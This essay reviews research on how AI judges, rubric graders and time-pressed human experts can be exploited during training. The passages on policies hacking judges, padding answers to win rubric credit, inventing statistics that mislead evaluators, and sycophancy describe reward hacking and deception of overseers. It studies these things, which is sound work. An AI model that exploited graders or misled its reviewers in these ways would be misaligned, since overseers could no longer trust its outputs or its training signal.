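Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used separate models for the policy and the judge. Policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters wrote full solutions to school problems, and fixed judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters graded them without a reference answer. In 12 pairings of policy and judge, no policy's average accuracy on new problems rose by more than 0.04, roughly the sampling error of the test. But the judges accepted more answers in all 11 pairings for which Wang recorded acceptance.

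| Judge | Policy | Accuracy, before and after | Share accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.5B | 0.33, 0.02 | 0.62, 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.33, 0.09 | 0.68, 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.33, 0.25 | 0.57, 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.47, 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.61, 0.61 | 0.66, 0.78 |

The gap reaches 0.98 in the top row. A ceiling calculated from the starting accuracy would have been 0.67, so an overseer relying on it would have underestimated the danger.

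Most of the answers that the judges wrongly accepted were fluent solutions containing a mistake. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 8 for Peter and 28 for Quincy, but then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge still accepted the answer, with a score of 0.82 out of 1. Among 220 accepted answers that Wang examined, the most common fault was a wrong plan (127 cases), followed by arithmetic slips (54).

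Wang also trained both policies on the correct answers. The larger one gained 5.4 points, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 9.6, so its failure to improve under the judges was due to their rewards. The smaller one gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so it might have stagnated under any reward in so short a run.

Training accuracy, the share of correct answers among the policies' random samples, looked better. It rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, in one case from 23% to 47%. In the four pairings Wang checked, the samples were mostly converging on the answer the policy gave when it always picked the most likely next token, and that answer was hardly more accurate than before. A single random answer is therefore more likely to be correct, but the policy has learned to solve few new problems. The same pattern appeared early in training on the correct answers, so it isn't a sign of exploitation.

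Judges that were more accurate before training tended to be exploited less. Wang measured accuracy as how often a judge scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one, and depth of exploitation as the share of initially rejected wrong answers that the judge would later accept. The correlation between the two was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). With the smaller policy, the depth was 0.98 for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 0.82 for the 3-billion one and 0.37 for the 7-billion one. Size alone was a poor predictor, since a Llama judge with 8 billion parameters reached 0.67 and an OLMo judge with 7 billion reached 0.85.

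A judge that is accurate on ordinary answers can still be exploited. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that model-based graders of mathematics did better than rule-based ones in static tests but were more vulnerable in training. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) compared two graders that could see the reference answer. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate grader in all three runs and the other in one, because the more accurate grader accepted certain meaningless strings far more often. For each such flaw, the researchers multiplied how often the starting policy produced it by how often the judge accepted it. The flaw with the highest product was the first one exploited in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred. The researchers had planted the flaws in the policy's training data because the policy almost never produced them naturally.

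Wang mainly asked whether a judge's own ability or its lead over the policy determines how soon exploitation begins. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) models the success of oversight as a function of the difference in capability. If the lead determines the timing, the 3-billion-parameter judge should have resisted the smaller policy at least as long as the 7-billion-parameter judge resisted the larger one, because its lead was greater. Instead, it was exploited 3.5 times sooner. A second planned comparison also favored the judge's own ability, but 12 pairings were too few to separate the two explanations statistically. The design barely tested judges weaker than their policies, because the only judge smaller than its policy solved 58.5% of the problems and the policy solved 61%.

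Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied that case in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, mainly to test debate as a defence. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. The model's accuracy began slightly below the judge's, which was about 67%, rose to about 73%, and then declined while its reward kept rising. Training on the judge's approval therefore took the model past the judge's own accuracy before exploitation took over. Making the judge even weaker sped up the exploitation, but this both lowers the judge's ability and widens the gap between judge and model, so it can't show which of the two matters.

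### A frontier judge with and without the key

These training experiments used fairly small judges, apart from the one by Kenton and colleagues. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested Claude Opus 5.5 as a judge of answers to 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as the median efficiency of a certain type. They computed the correct answers from 45,441 device records. The judge graded 4,530 answers from six systems with the answer key, with the material the system had retrieved, and with neither. Kappa measures agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

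| What Claude Opus 5.5 saw | Kappa | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 0.982 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Retrieved material | 0.576 | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| Question and answer only | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% |

The retrieved passages hardly helped, because a few excerpts can't confirm a figure that depends on hundreds of articles. Making the judge commit to its own answer first would probably not help either, since it couldn't calculate the figure from those excerpts.

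The judge was most lenient with the most accurate system, which queried the database of device records. Without the answer key, it accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers and estimated the system's accuracy at 66.4%, but the true figure was 52.6%. It accepted 26.0% of the wrong answers when given the queries and their results, and 0.8% when given the key. Two small Qwen3 judges without the key ranked a system that looked nothing up as the best of the six, although only 4.2% of its answers were correct.

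Han and colleagues did not train a policy, so these errors arose without any training pressure to exploit them. The errors were also easy to miss in the overall accuracy. With the retrieved material, Claude Opus 5.5 put the six systems' overall accuracy at 20.8%, close to the true 20.4%, because the wrong answers it accepted nearly cancelled out the correct ones it rejected. Training would upset that balance by rewarding the policy for wrong answers the judge accepts and penalising it for correct answers the judge rejects.

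## Rubric scores tested against independent judges

Most open-ended questions have no answer key. If a patient asks what might be causing neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, many answers could be good. For such questions, developers often write a rubric for each prompt, and a grader (usually a language model) marks each criterion as met or unmet. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria. If a criterion describes a fault, an answer earns that criterion's weight by avoiding the fault.

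*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a rubric with 32 criteria for the car accident question. The example below uses three of them, with their weights, and two invented ones about emergency care and medical terms.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient to get emergency care now | 10 | met | unmet |
| Avoids stating a single certain diagnosis | 9 | met | met |
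| States that the pain followed a car accident | 8 | met | met |
| Describes whiplash as a common cause | 7 | unmet | met |
| Explains medical terms | 6 | unmet | met |
| **Score** | 40 | 27/40 = 0.68 | 30/40 = 0.75 |

The long answer wins even though it leaves out the most important advice, because the two criteria that only it meets are worth 13 points together, more than the 10 points for emergency care. Here the grader applied the criteria correctly, but a grader that misread them could also inflate the score. Developers need to know which problem they have, because a better grader would fix only the misreading.

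### When the grader misapplies the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues measured the two problems separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong grader. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the same answers against the same rubrics, but its marks were not used in training. On the starting model's answers, the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both fields.

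Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the grader now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel judges reject. If a policy gains credit for criteria weighted 10, 6 and 4, and the judges unanimously reject only the first, the rate is 50%.

| Grader used in training | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
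|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, nearly two-thirds of the policy's new credit was for criteria that no panel judge thought it had met. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, this share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so the problem isn't limited to small models.

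The rate can rise without any increase in exploitation. It is a share of new credits, so when real gains dwindle, the grader's errors make up more of the total. In the weak-grader medical run, the panel's score for the answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450 while the grader's score kept rising. By the panel's standard, the policy ended well above its starting point, but its later gains in the grader's score were false. Its HealthBench score similarly rose from 0.21 to 0.29, then fell to 0.28. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.32 on HealthBench and stayed there.

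Mahmoud and colleagues also had language models sort 53,447 undeserved credits by type. In about a third of them, the criterion required two things and the grader accepted one. In others, the grader checked only that the answer was on the right topic (21%) or inferred a statement that the answer never made (18%). The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policy apparently gained more credit through the kinds of error the graders were already making, rather than through new ones.

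### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Asking three frontier models to mark every criterion at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a measure that needs no outside judge, called the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have the policy write ten answers to each test prompt. The gap is the average log-probability per token that the same policy assigns to those answers without the rubric in its instructions, minus the average with it.

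If a typical token in these answers has a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it, the gap is log 0.40 − log 0.50, or about −0.22. A gap of zero would mean that the policy already writes the same way without the rubric as with it.

Answers written with the rubric make a good target because the panel scores them much higher than ordinary answers. On medical questions, the panel gave the starting model 0.75 when the model could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. In the weak-grader run, the answers written with the rubric stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, so a shrinking gap meant the ordinary answers were catching up.

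Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. Any two curves that rise for most of a run will correlate strongly, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in every run, whereas the training grader's score peaked at or near the end, even when the panel's had already begun to fall. In the weak-grader medical runs with the three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's peak would have lowered the panel's score by at most 0.13 points out of 100. Stopping at the grader's peak would have lowered it by 0.45 to 1.81 points, so the warning was accurate but there was little damage to prevent. The researchers trained each configuration only once.

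### When the rubric leaves things out

The strong grader applied the rubric almost as the panel did, but when the panel judged without the rubric, it usually found the answers worse after training with that grader. The three panel models compared the trained policy's medical answers with the starting model's. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when judging without it. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric, and these ratings show how the answers had changed.

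| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The self-internalization gap did not reveal this decline. It kept narrowing until the end of the run because it measures how much of the rubric the policy has learned, including the rubric's faults.

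Mahmoud and colleagues trace the decline to an imbalance in the rubrics. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to criteria that reward the absence of errors or other faults. A rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way it might be misleading or bloated. During training, the answers nearly tripled in length. The share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

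Longer answers also contained more false claims. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training, the answers that met more presence criteria had more false claims mainly because they made more claims. The proportion of false claims was no higher. This evidence is correlational, since nobody retrained the policy on rubrics with a different balance.

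The judges without the rubric were not entirely neutral either, because their instructions were to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Judges with other instructions might have given more weight to completeness. The size of the decline also depends on the questions. On HealthBench's questions, the trained policy's overall rating was only slightly lower than the starting model's (4.41 against 4.64).

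### Changing only how the criteria combine

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found the same reversal but attributed it to the weighted sum. The study trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured coverage and appropriateness, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro judging both. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on separate physician-written criteria, kept out of training, for whether the answer gets the main decision right for the particular user. Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0.

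One user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, including one against burying an emergency referral in a wordy answer.

The proposed remedy is to group the criteria and give an answer a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in that group. In the car accident example, if the first three criteria form one group (weight 27) and the other two form another (weight 13), the short answer still scores 0.68, but the long one falls from 0.75 to 0.33.

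Grouping also changes what the policy gains from each criterion. Under the weighted sum, a policy that starts always stating that the pain followed an accident, having never done so before, gains 8/40, or 0.20, whatever else its answers contain. If the criteria are met independently, the gain under grouping is the group's share of the weight times the chance that the answer meets the rest of the group. For a policy that recommends emergency care in 10% of its answers and avoids a premature diagnosis in 90%, that is

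27/40 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 0.06

If the policy met both criteria in 90% of its answers, the gain would be 0.55. Meeting the easy criterion adds little until the policy also meets the hard one.

The full method, ProRubric, has a language model sort the criteria into two to five groups and rewrite each group as a paragraph that ends with a condition for failure. For the car accident question, the emergency group fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent. To isolate the effect of combining the criteria, the researchers also tested a version that grouped the criteria but kept their original wording, and another in which a grader read the original list and gave one overall score.

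| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, response limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled in weight | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, strongest KL penalty tested | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Original criteria in joint groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
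| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and the single overall score recovered slightly more. Length alone doesn't explain the loss, since answers 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate. The KL penalty preserved most of the appropriateness but prevented most of the gain in coverage.

The failure of reweighting is awkward for the simplest account, in which easy criteria just outweigh critical ones. Tripling the weight on emergency care would reverse the result in the car accident example, but it didn't help in training. One possible reason is that a long answer can satisfy a heavily weighted criterion and still bury the advice, which the physicians' criteria penalise and the training rubric does not. (The reweighting also changed some minor criteria, removing the credit for formatting and duplicates.)

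None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the starting level. Credit still adds up across groups, so ProRubric's policy also gained by writing more. Its answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the starting model. Fine-tuning on example answers did better, raising appropriateness to 66.3 and coverage to about 35, even though the dataset's developers had chosen each example as the best of six answers by rubric score. This light selection by rubric did no visible harm, though the fine-tuned model lost about five points on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions.

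The researchers also found a way to spot the problem before training. They edited the starting model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward, a weighted sum of criterion scores, changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it. Using excellent answers to refine a rubric may add better criteria, but if the reward adds them up, a policy can still make up for a low score on one criterion with a high score on another.

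The reversal doesn't occur everywhere. In a blind comparison without a rubric, two judges chose between the starting model and the policy trained on the weighted sum. The table shows how often each judge preferred the starting model, excluding ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers.

| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 66% | 94% |
| Science | 1% | 90% |
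| Dialogue | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | 0% | 1% |

Both judges rated the writing as much better after training, but they disagreed almost completely about science. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy's science answers, but when asked directly about padding, it rated almost none of them as free of padding, compared with 35% to 42% of the starting model's answers. It seems to have given the extra completeness more weight than the padding. An overseer using either judge alone would have reached a confident conclusion about science.

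### What the outside judges are worth

Both studies rely on language models to identify undeserved scores. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each field as met or unmet. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally and is 100 when agreement is perfect. The panel's members and the strong grader scored 79 to 81, and the weak grader scored about 75. Experts grading such criteria agree with one another at roughly the panel's level, so the panel is a reasonable substitute for one more expert.

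But by this test the panel was no more accurate than the strong grader it was auditing, so some of the new credits it rejected in the strong-grader runs may have been deserved. Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates lower bounds because a rejection must be unanimous, but unanimity doesn't protect against blind spots the judges share. The panel's errors are less likely to explain the steep rise under the weak grader, because the panel stayed the same throughout. The experts had also marked answers by GPT-4 models, not by a policy trained to score well with a grader.

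In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro served as a judge and scored 0.62 against physicians' labels, close to the average physician's 0.65. On complex responses, it scored only 0.45, compared with 0.57 for the average physician. Its ratings showed appropriateness falling by 28 points, while ratings from a judge in the same family as the training grader showed a fall of only 8. A judge too similar to the grader can therefore miss most of the decline.

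These checks cover only single criteria. The finding that the starting model's answers were better overall rests on judgments of whole answers, which Mahmoud and colleagues did not compare with experts' judgments. Models can be much worse at overall judgments, at least when the subject is research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer.

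Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. At first, two researchers agreed about which proposal was better only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Agreement was 68% for revised scores given with strong confidence. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on these pairs 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where they could check this directly, agreement was 83%.

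The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time, and none of the others did clearly better than guessing. With so few pairs, each figure is uncertain by about 10 points. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, even though both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

Part of the difficulty resembles the rubric problem. Each proposal answered a question, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. The models focused on how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 reached 69% accuracy on the other 74 pairs, so its judgment of research may be better than its overall score suggests.

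The human judgments are also an unreliable standard. The discussions showed that researchers disagreed most often about how well a technique would work (23% of disagreements) or how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility (21%). In another 17%, one of them had misread the proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objects that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and couldn't search the web, so neither had the resources to form a considered opinion.

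A model can disagree with experts about research and still be right. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scored models by the results of their experiments instead of by experts' opinions. On eight AI research problems, a model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same score, though the 95% interval for its advantage ran from 1.15 to 4.37 times. Designing experiments is a different task from ranking proposals, so this doesn't contradict the low scores on TASTE. But a model that understood research better than the experts could outscore them on *TasteVal*, whereas TASTE would count its better judgments as errors wherever the experts had chosen the other proposal.

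## Human experts comparing model work with human work

Professionals can judge whole pieces of work without a rubric, and can compare a model's work directly with a colleague's. How well their preference reflects the quality of the work depends on what they can check and how much time they have.

### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) introduced an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied a finished deliverable for each, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck, as the reference answer. A task takes a professional about 7 hours on average, so these references should be much harder to beat than the hurried Reddit summaries that raters once ranked below a model's summaries.

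For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation received the request, its files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, which they ranked. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model produced three deliverables per task, and three experts graded each deliverable.

The experts may sometimes have guessed which deliverable came from a model. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames but did not change the style or content of the deliverables. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

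Two experts who graded the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time, counting half credit when only one of them called a tie. Choosing at random among win, tie and loss would give about 56%. An automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 66% of the time. It agreed less often on work by capable OpenAI models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own answers.

The researchers also asked other experts to review tasks that GPT-5 had lost. In about 23% of the ratings, the second expert thought GPT-5's work was better. In about 29%, the expert called it unfit for use, including 3% in which the expert called it catastrophic, a label that covered errors such as a wrong diagnosis. Most often, the expert found the work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. The review covered only losses, so it could not reveal dangerous errors that the first graders had missed in GPT-5's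 winning work.

### From 48% to 85%

In September 2025, the best model on GDPval was Claude Opus 4.1, which beat or tied with the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. By December, Arora (2025) was discussing a win rate of 70.9% in *GDPVAL*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of comparisons, compared with 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. If these figures come from the same 220 tasks, each has a sampling error of about two points. The order of the top models is therefore uncertain, but the rise since 2025 is far too large to be due to chance.

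OpenAI has since released stronger models. The evaluation tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* contain no GDPval score, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* also notes.

These headline figures count every tie in the model's favour. If a model won 45% of comparisons, tied 40% and lost 15%, its rate of wins or ties would be 85%, but the professional's rate, counted the same way, would be 55%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, notes that the public leaderboard also reports wins alone. The wins-only rate is the better measure of whether a model surpasses the reference.

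A high win rate could come from a bias that the graders share, most obviously a preference for work that looks good. Random grading errors can't explain it, because randomly reversed verdicts would move the model's share of the decided comparisons towards 50% and make its lead look smaller than it really is.

Some evidence suggests that appearance matters. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and stood out for formatting and layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) breaks down Claude's win rate by file type: 14% for plain text, 46% for PDFs, 45% for Excel files and 48% for PowerPoint. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations, so format may not explain the difference. They also prompted GPT-5 to check its work, mostly for formatting faults, and its win rate rose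 by five points. Better formatting is a real improvement for a client who needs a slide deck, but the win rate can't show how much of a model's lead comes from presentation rather than substance.

A win is also weak evidence of how well a model would do on work unlike the benchmark's tasks. The prompts supply the full context, but in most jobs workers have to find it themselves. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse. The benchmark excludes tasks that depend on proprietary software, extensive tacit knowledge or talking to other people. Models also won less often on longer tasks. The experts judged each deliverable before anyone had used it, so a winning sales forecast might still have turned out wrong.

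### Trying to improve the model's answer

In OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), one group of physicians answered health questions unaided. A second group could see answers from OpenAI's September 2024 models and tried to write better ones, and a third did the same with answers from its April 2025 models. GPT-4.1 then scored all the answers against the physicians' rubrics.

The unaided physicians scored lowest. Physicians who worked from the 2024 model answers improved them on average, but those who worked from the 2025 answers did not. Writing chat replies is not a normal part of a physician's job, so the unaided scores are weak evidence of how well physicians treat patients.

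A physician who prefers the model's answer to a colleague's shows only that the colleague's was worse, and both may be poor. Asking physicians to improve the model's answer is a different test, because they can keep everything good in it, so even one small correction should raise its quality. If many physicians try and fail to raise its score, either the answer has few faults that they can find, or the score doesn't register their corrections.

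HealthBench can't fully separate these explanations because it measures the outcome with a rubric score. Suppose an answer meets criteria worth 30 points out of 40. A physician corrects a misleading sentence that no criterion mentions and deletes a list of unlikely diagnoses that had earned 5 points. The score falls to 25, even though the answer may now be safer and clearer. Policies trained on medical rubrics also scored higher by adding this kind of padding.

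When experts try to improve a model's answer, a successful correction is more informative than a failed attempt. If a physician points out a wrong dose, anyone can look up the dose and confirm that the answer could be improved. A failed attempt could mean either that the answer had no such error or that the physician missed it.

A table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a length-adjusted score of 63.4% for the model on a related benchmark, HealthBench Professional. The adjustment addresses the padding problem, but the table compares Astra only with other models, so it does not repeat the experiment with physicians.

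### People who approve wrong answers

GDPval and HealthBench had no answer key that could show when the experts were wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) used tasks with known answers and measured how well people judged a model's answers before and after its training.

In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people experienced in reading and question answering, many of them teachers, writers or editors. They had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The correct answers came from three to five people who worked without a time limit.

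In the second task, a model wrote programs for difficult coding problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average.

The policies were small, with 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, the researchers trained one policy on a reward model fitted to human judgments of similar arguments, and another on a reward model fitted to general chatbot preferences. The programming policy earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, people likewise relied mostly on a few simple tests of their own. The reward matched their verdicts almost as well as one person's verdicts matched another's.

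Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs, but people approved more of the answers.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

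The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. On the reading task, guessing would produce wrong verdicts half the time, and people did worse than that after the model was trained on the task-specific reward.

Lack of effort does not explain why the evaluators got worse, since the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators got worse, depending on the run, so a few gullible people did not cause the result. When the researchers used correctness as the reward, the policies became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often.

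The trained policies' mistakes were harder to spot. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and some cited invented statistics. One evaluator approved a wrong answer about academic publishing because the "statement and statistics" supported it. The trained policies' wrong programs had fewer functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and some of these programs passed them all. In one case, the trained policy's program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the starting model's program failed the evaluator's tests but passed 58.3% of the full set.

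A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, didn't help the researchers either. It separated good programs from bad almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the policies in this study.

The time limit matters a great deal because nobody could read a whole 5,000-token passage in three minutes. At an ordinary reading speed, it takes about a quarter of an hour. Wen and colleagues did not vary the limit, so they can't say how much a longer one would have helped, though the people who set the correct answers had unlimited time.

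In a 2025 LessWrong post, reviewers of the study's code disputed the explanation, arguing that bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments, they did not find the effect. People working under time limits did accept many more of these policies' wrong answers, but if the reviewers are right, the study is much weaker evidence that ordinary training on human preferences produces such policies.

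### Experts who agree and are wrong

When there is no answer key, researchers often report how well the experts agree. A study of web pages shows why agreement is a poor substitute. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a page to randomly chosen visitors and counts which version leads to more sales or sign-ups. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, took pairs of screenshots from 50 such tests, all with a statistically significant winner, and asked 15 practitioners who had run A/B tests for at least two years which version had won.

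The practitioners were right 48.5% of the time and did no better when they felt confident (49.3%). A majority vote of all 15 got 24 of the 50 right. Yet the practitioners agreed well with one another, with a kappa of 0.53. Under the formula used earlier for panels of AI judges, the 15 were equivalent to about 1.8 independent experts.

If two practitioners chose each version about equally often, a kappa of 0.53 means they gave the same answer about 76% of the time. That is slightly higher than the 71% agreement among GDPval's graders, though the two measures differ a little. Agreement at this level doesn't guarantee accuracy.

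The likely cause is a shared set of beliefs about what makes a page sell, which AI judges seem to have learned too. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.74 but with the real outcomes at only about 0.2. In one test, two panels of AI judges voted 36 to 0 for an interactive sign-up process, but the plain form won. A policy trained on either group's preferences could learn to design pages that fit these beliefs. It would then beat human designers in expert comparisons without selling more.

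Dooskin's company sells AI predictions of A/B tests, and the study labels the result exploratory. It covered only 50 tests, so it could also have missed some skill among the practitioners. But an earlier survey had a similar result. More than 200 practitioners predicted eight tests and got 2.3 right on average, about what they would get by guessing at random. Screenshots may not contain enough information to predict how visitors will behave. GDPval's graders had an easier job because they could check a spreadsheet against its source files.

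### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

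Before OpenAI released the update, the model did well on the standard automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no launch test that measured it. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would let concerns like these block a launch even when the numbers look good.

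The A/B tests were a weaker check than they appeared because, like the new reward, they measured whether users liked an answer at the time. A model that had learned to please users in the moment would do well on both, so good A/B results added little evidence that the model had improved. The expert testers were few and imprecise, but they judged the model by a different standard.

### Blinding, time, expertise and checkable claims

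Blinding keeps a grader from rewarding or penalising work because of who made it, but persuasive work can still sway a blinded grader. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The AI's task in that study was to persuade people, so the results point to a possible risk for graders but don't measure how often models mislead them.

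Time lets a grader look past the surface, but it is expensive. GDPval's experts needed 109 minutes on average to assess a deliverable for the first time, while doing the task themselves took 404 minutes. GPT-5 worked about 90 times faster than the professionals. But suppose an expert reviews GPT-5's work and redoes the task whenever the work isn't better than a professional's, which happened 61% of the time. The expected time is then

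4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

That is only 1.12 times faster than doing the task without the model. To go faster, people have to spend less time checking, which moves them closer to the conditions in which Wen and colleagues found that people approved wrong answers.

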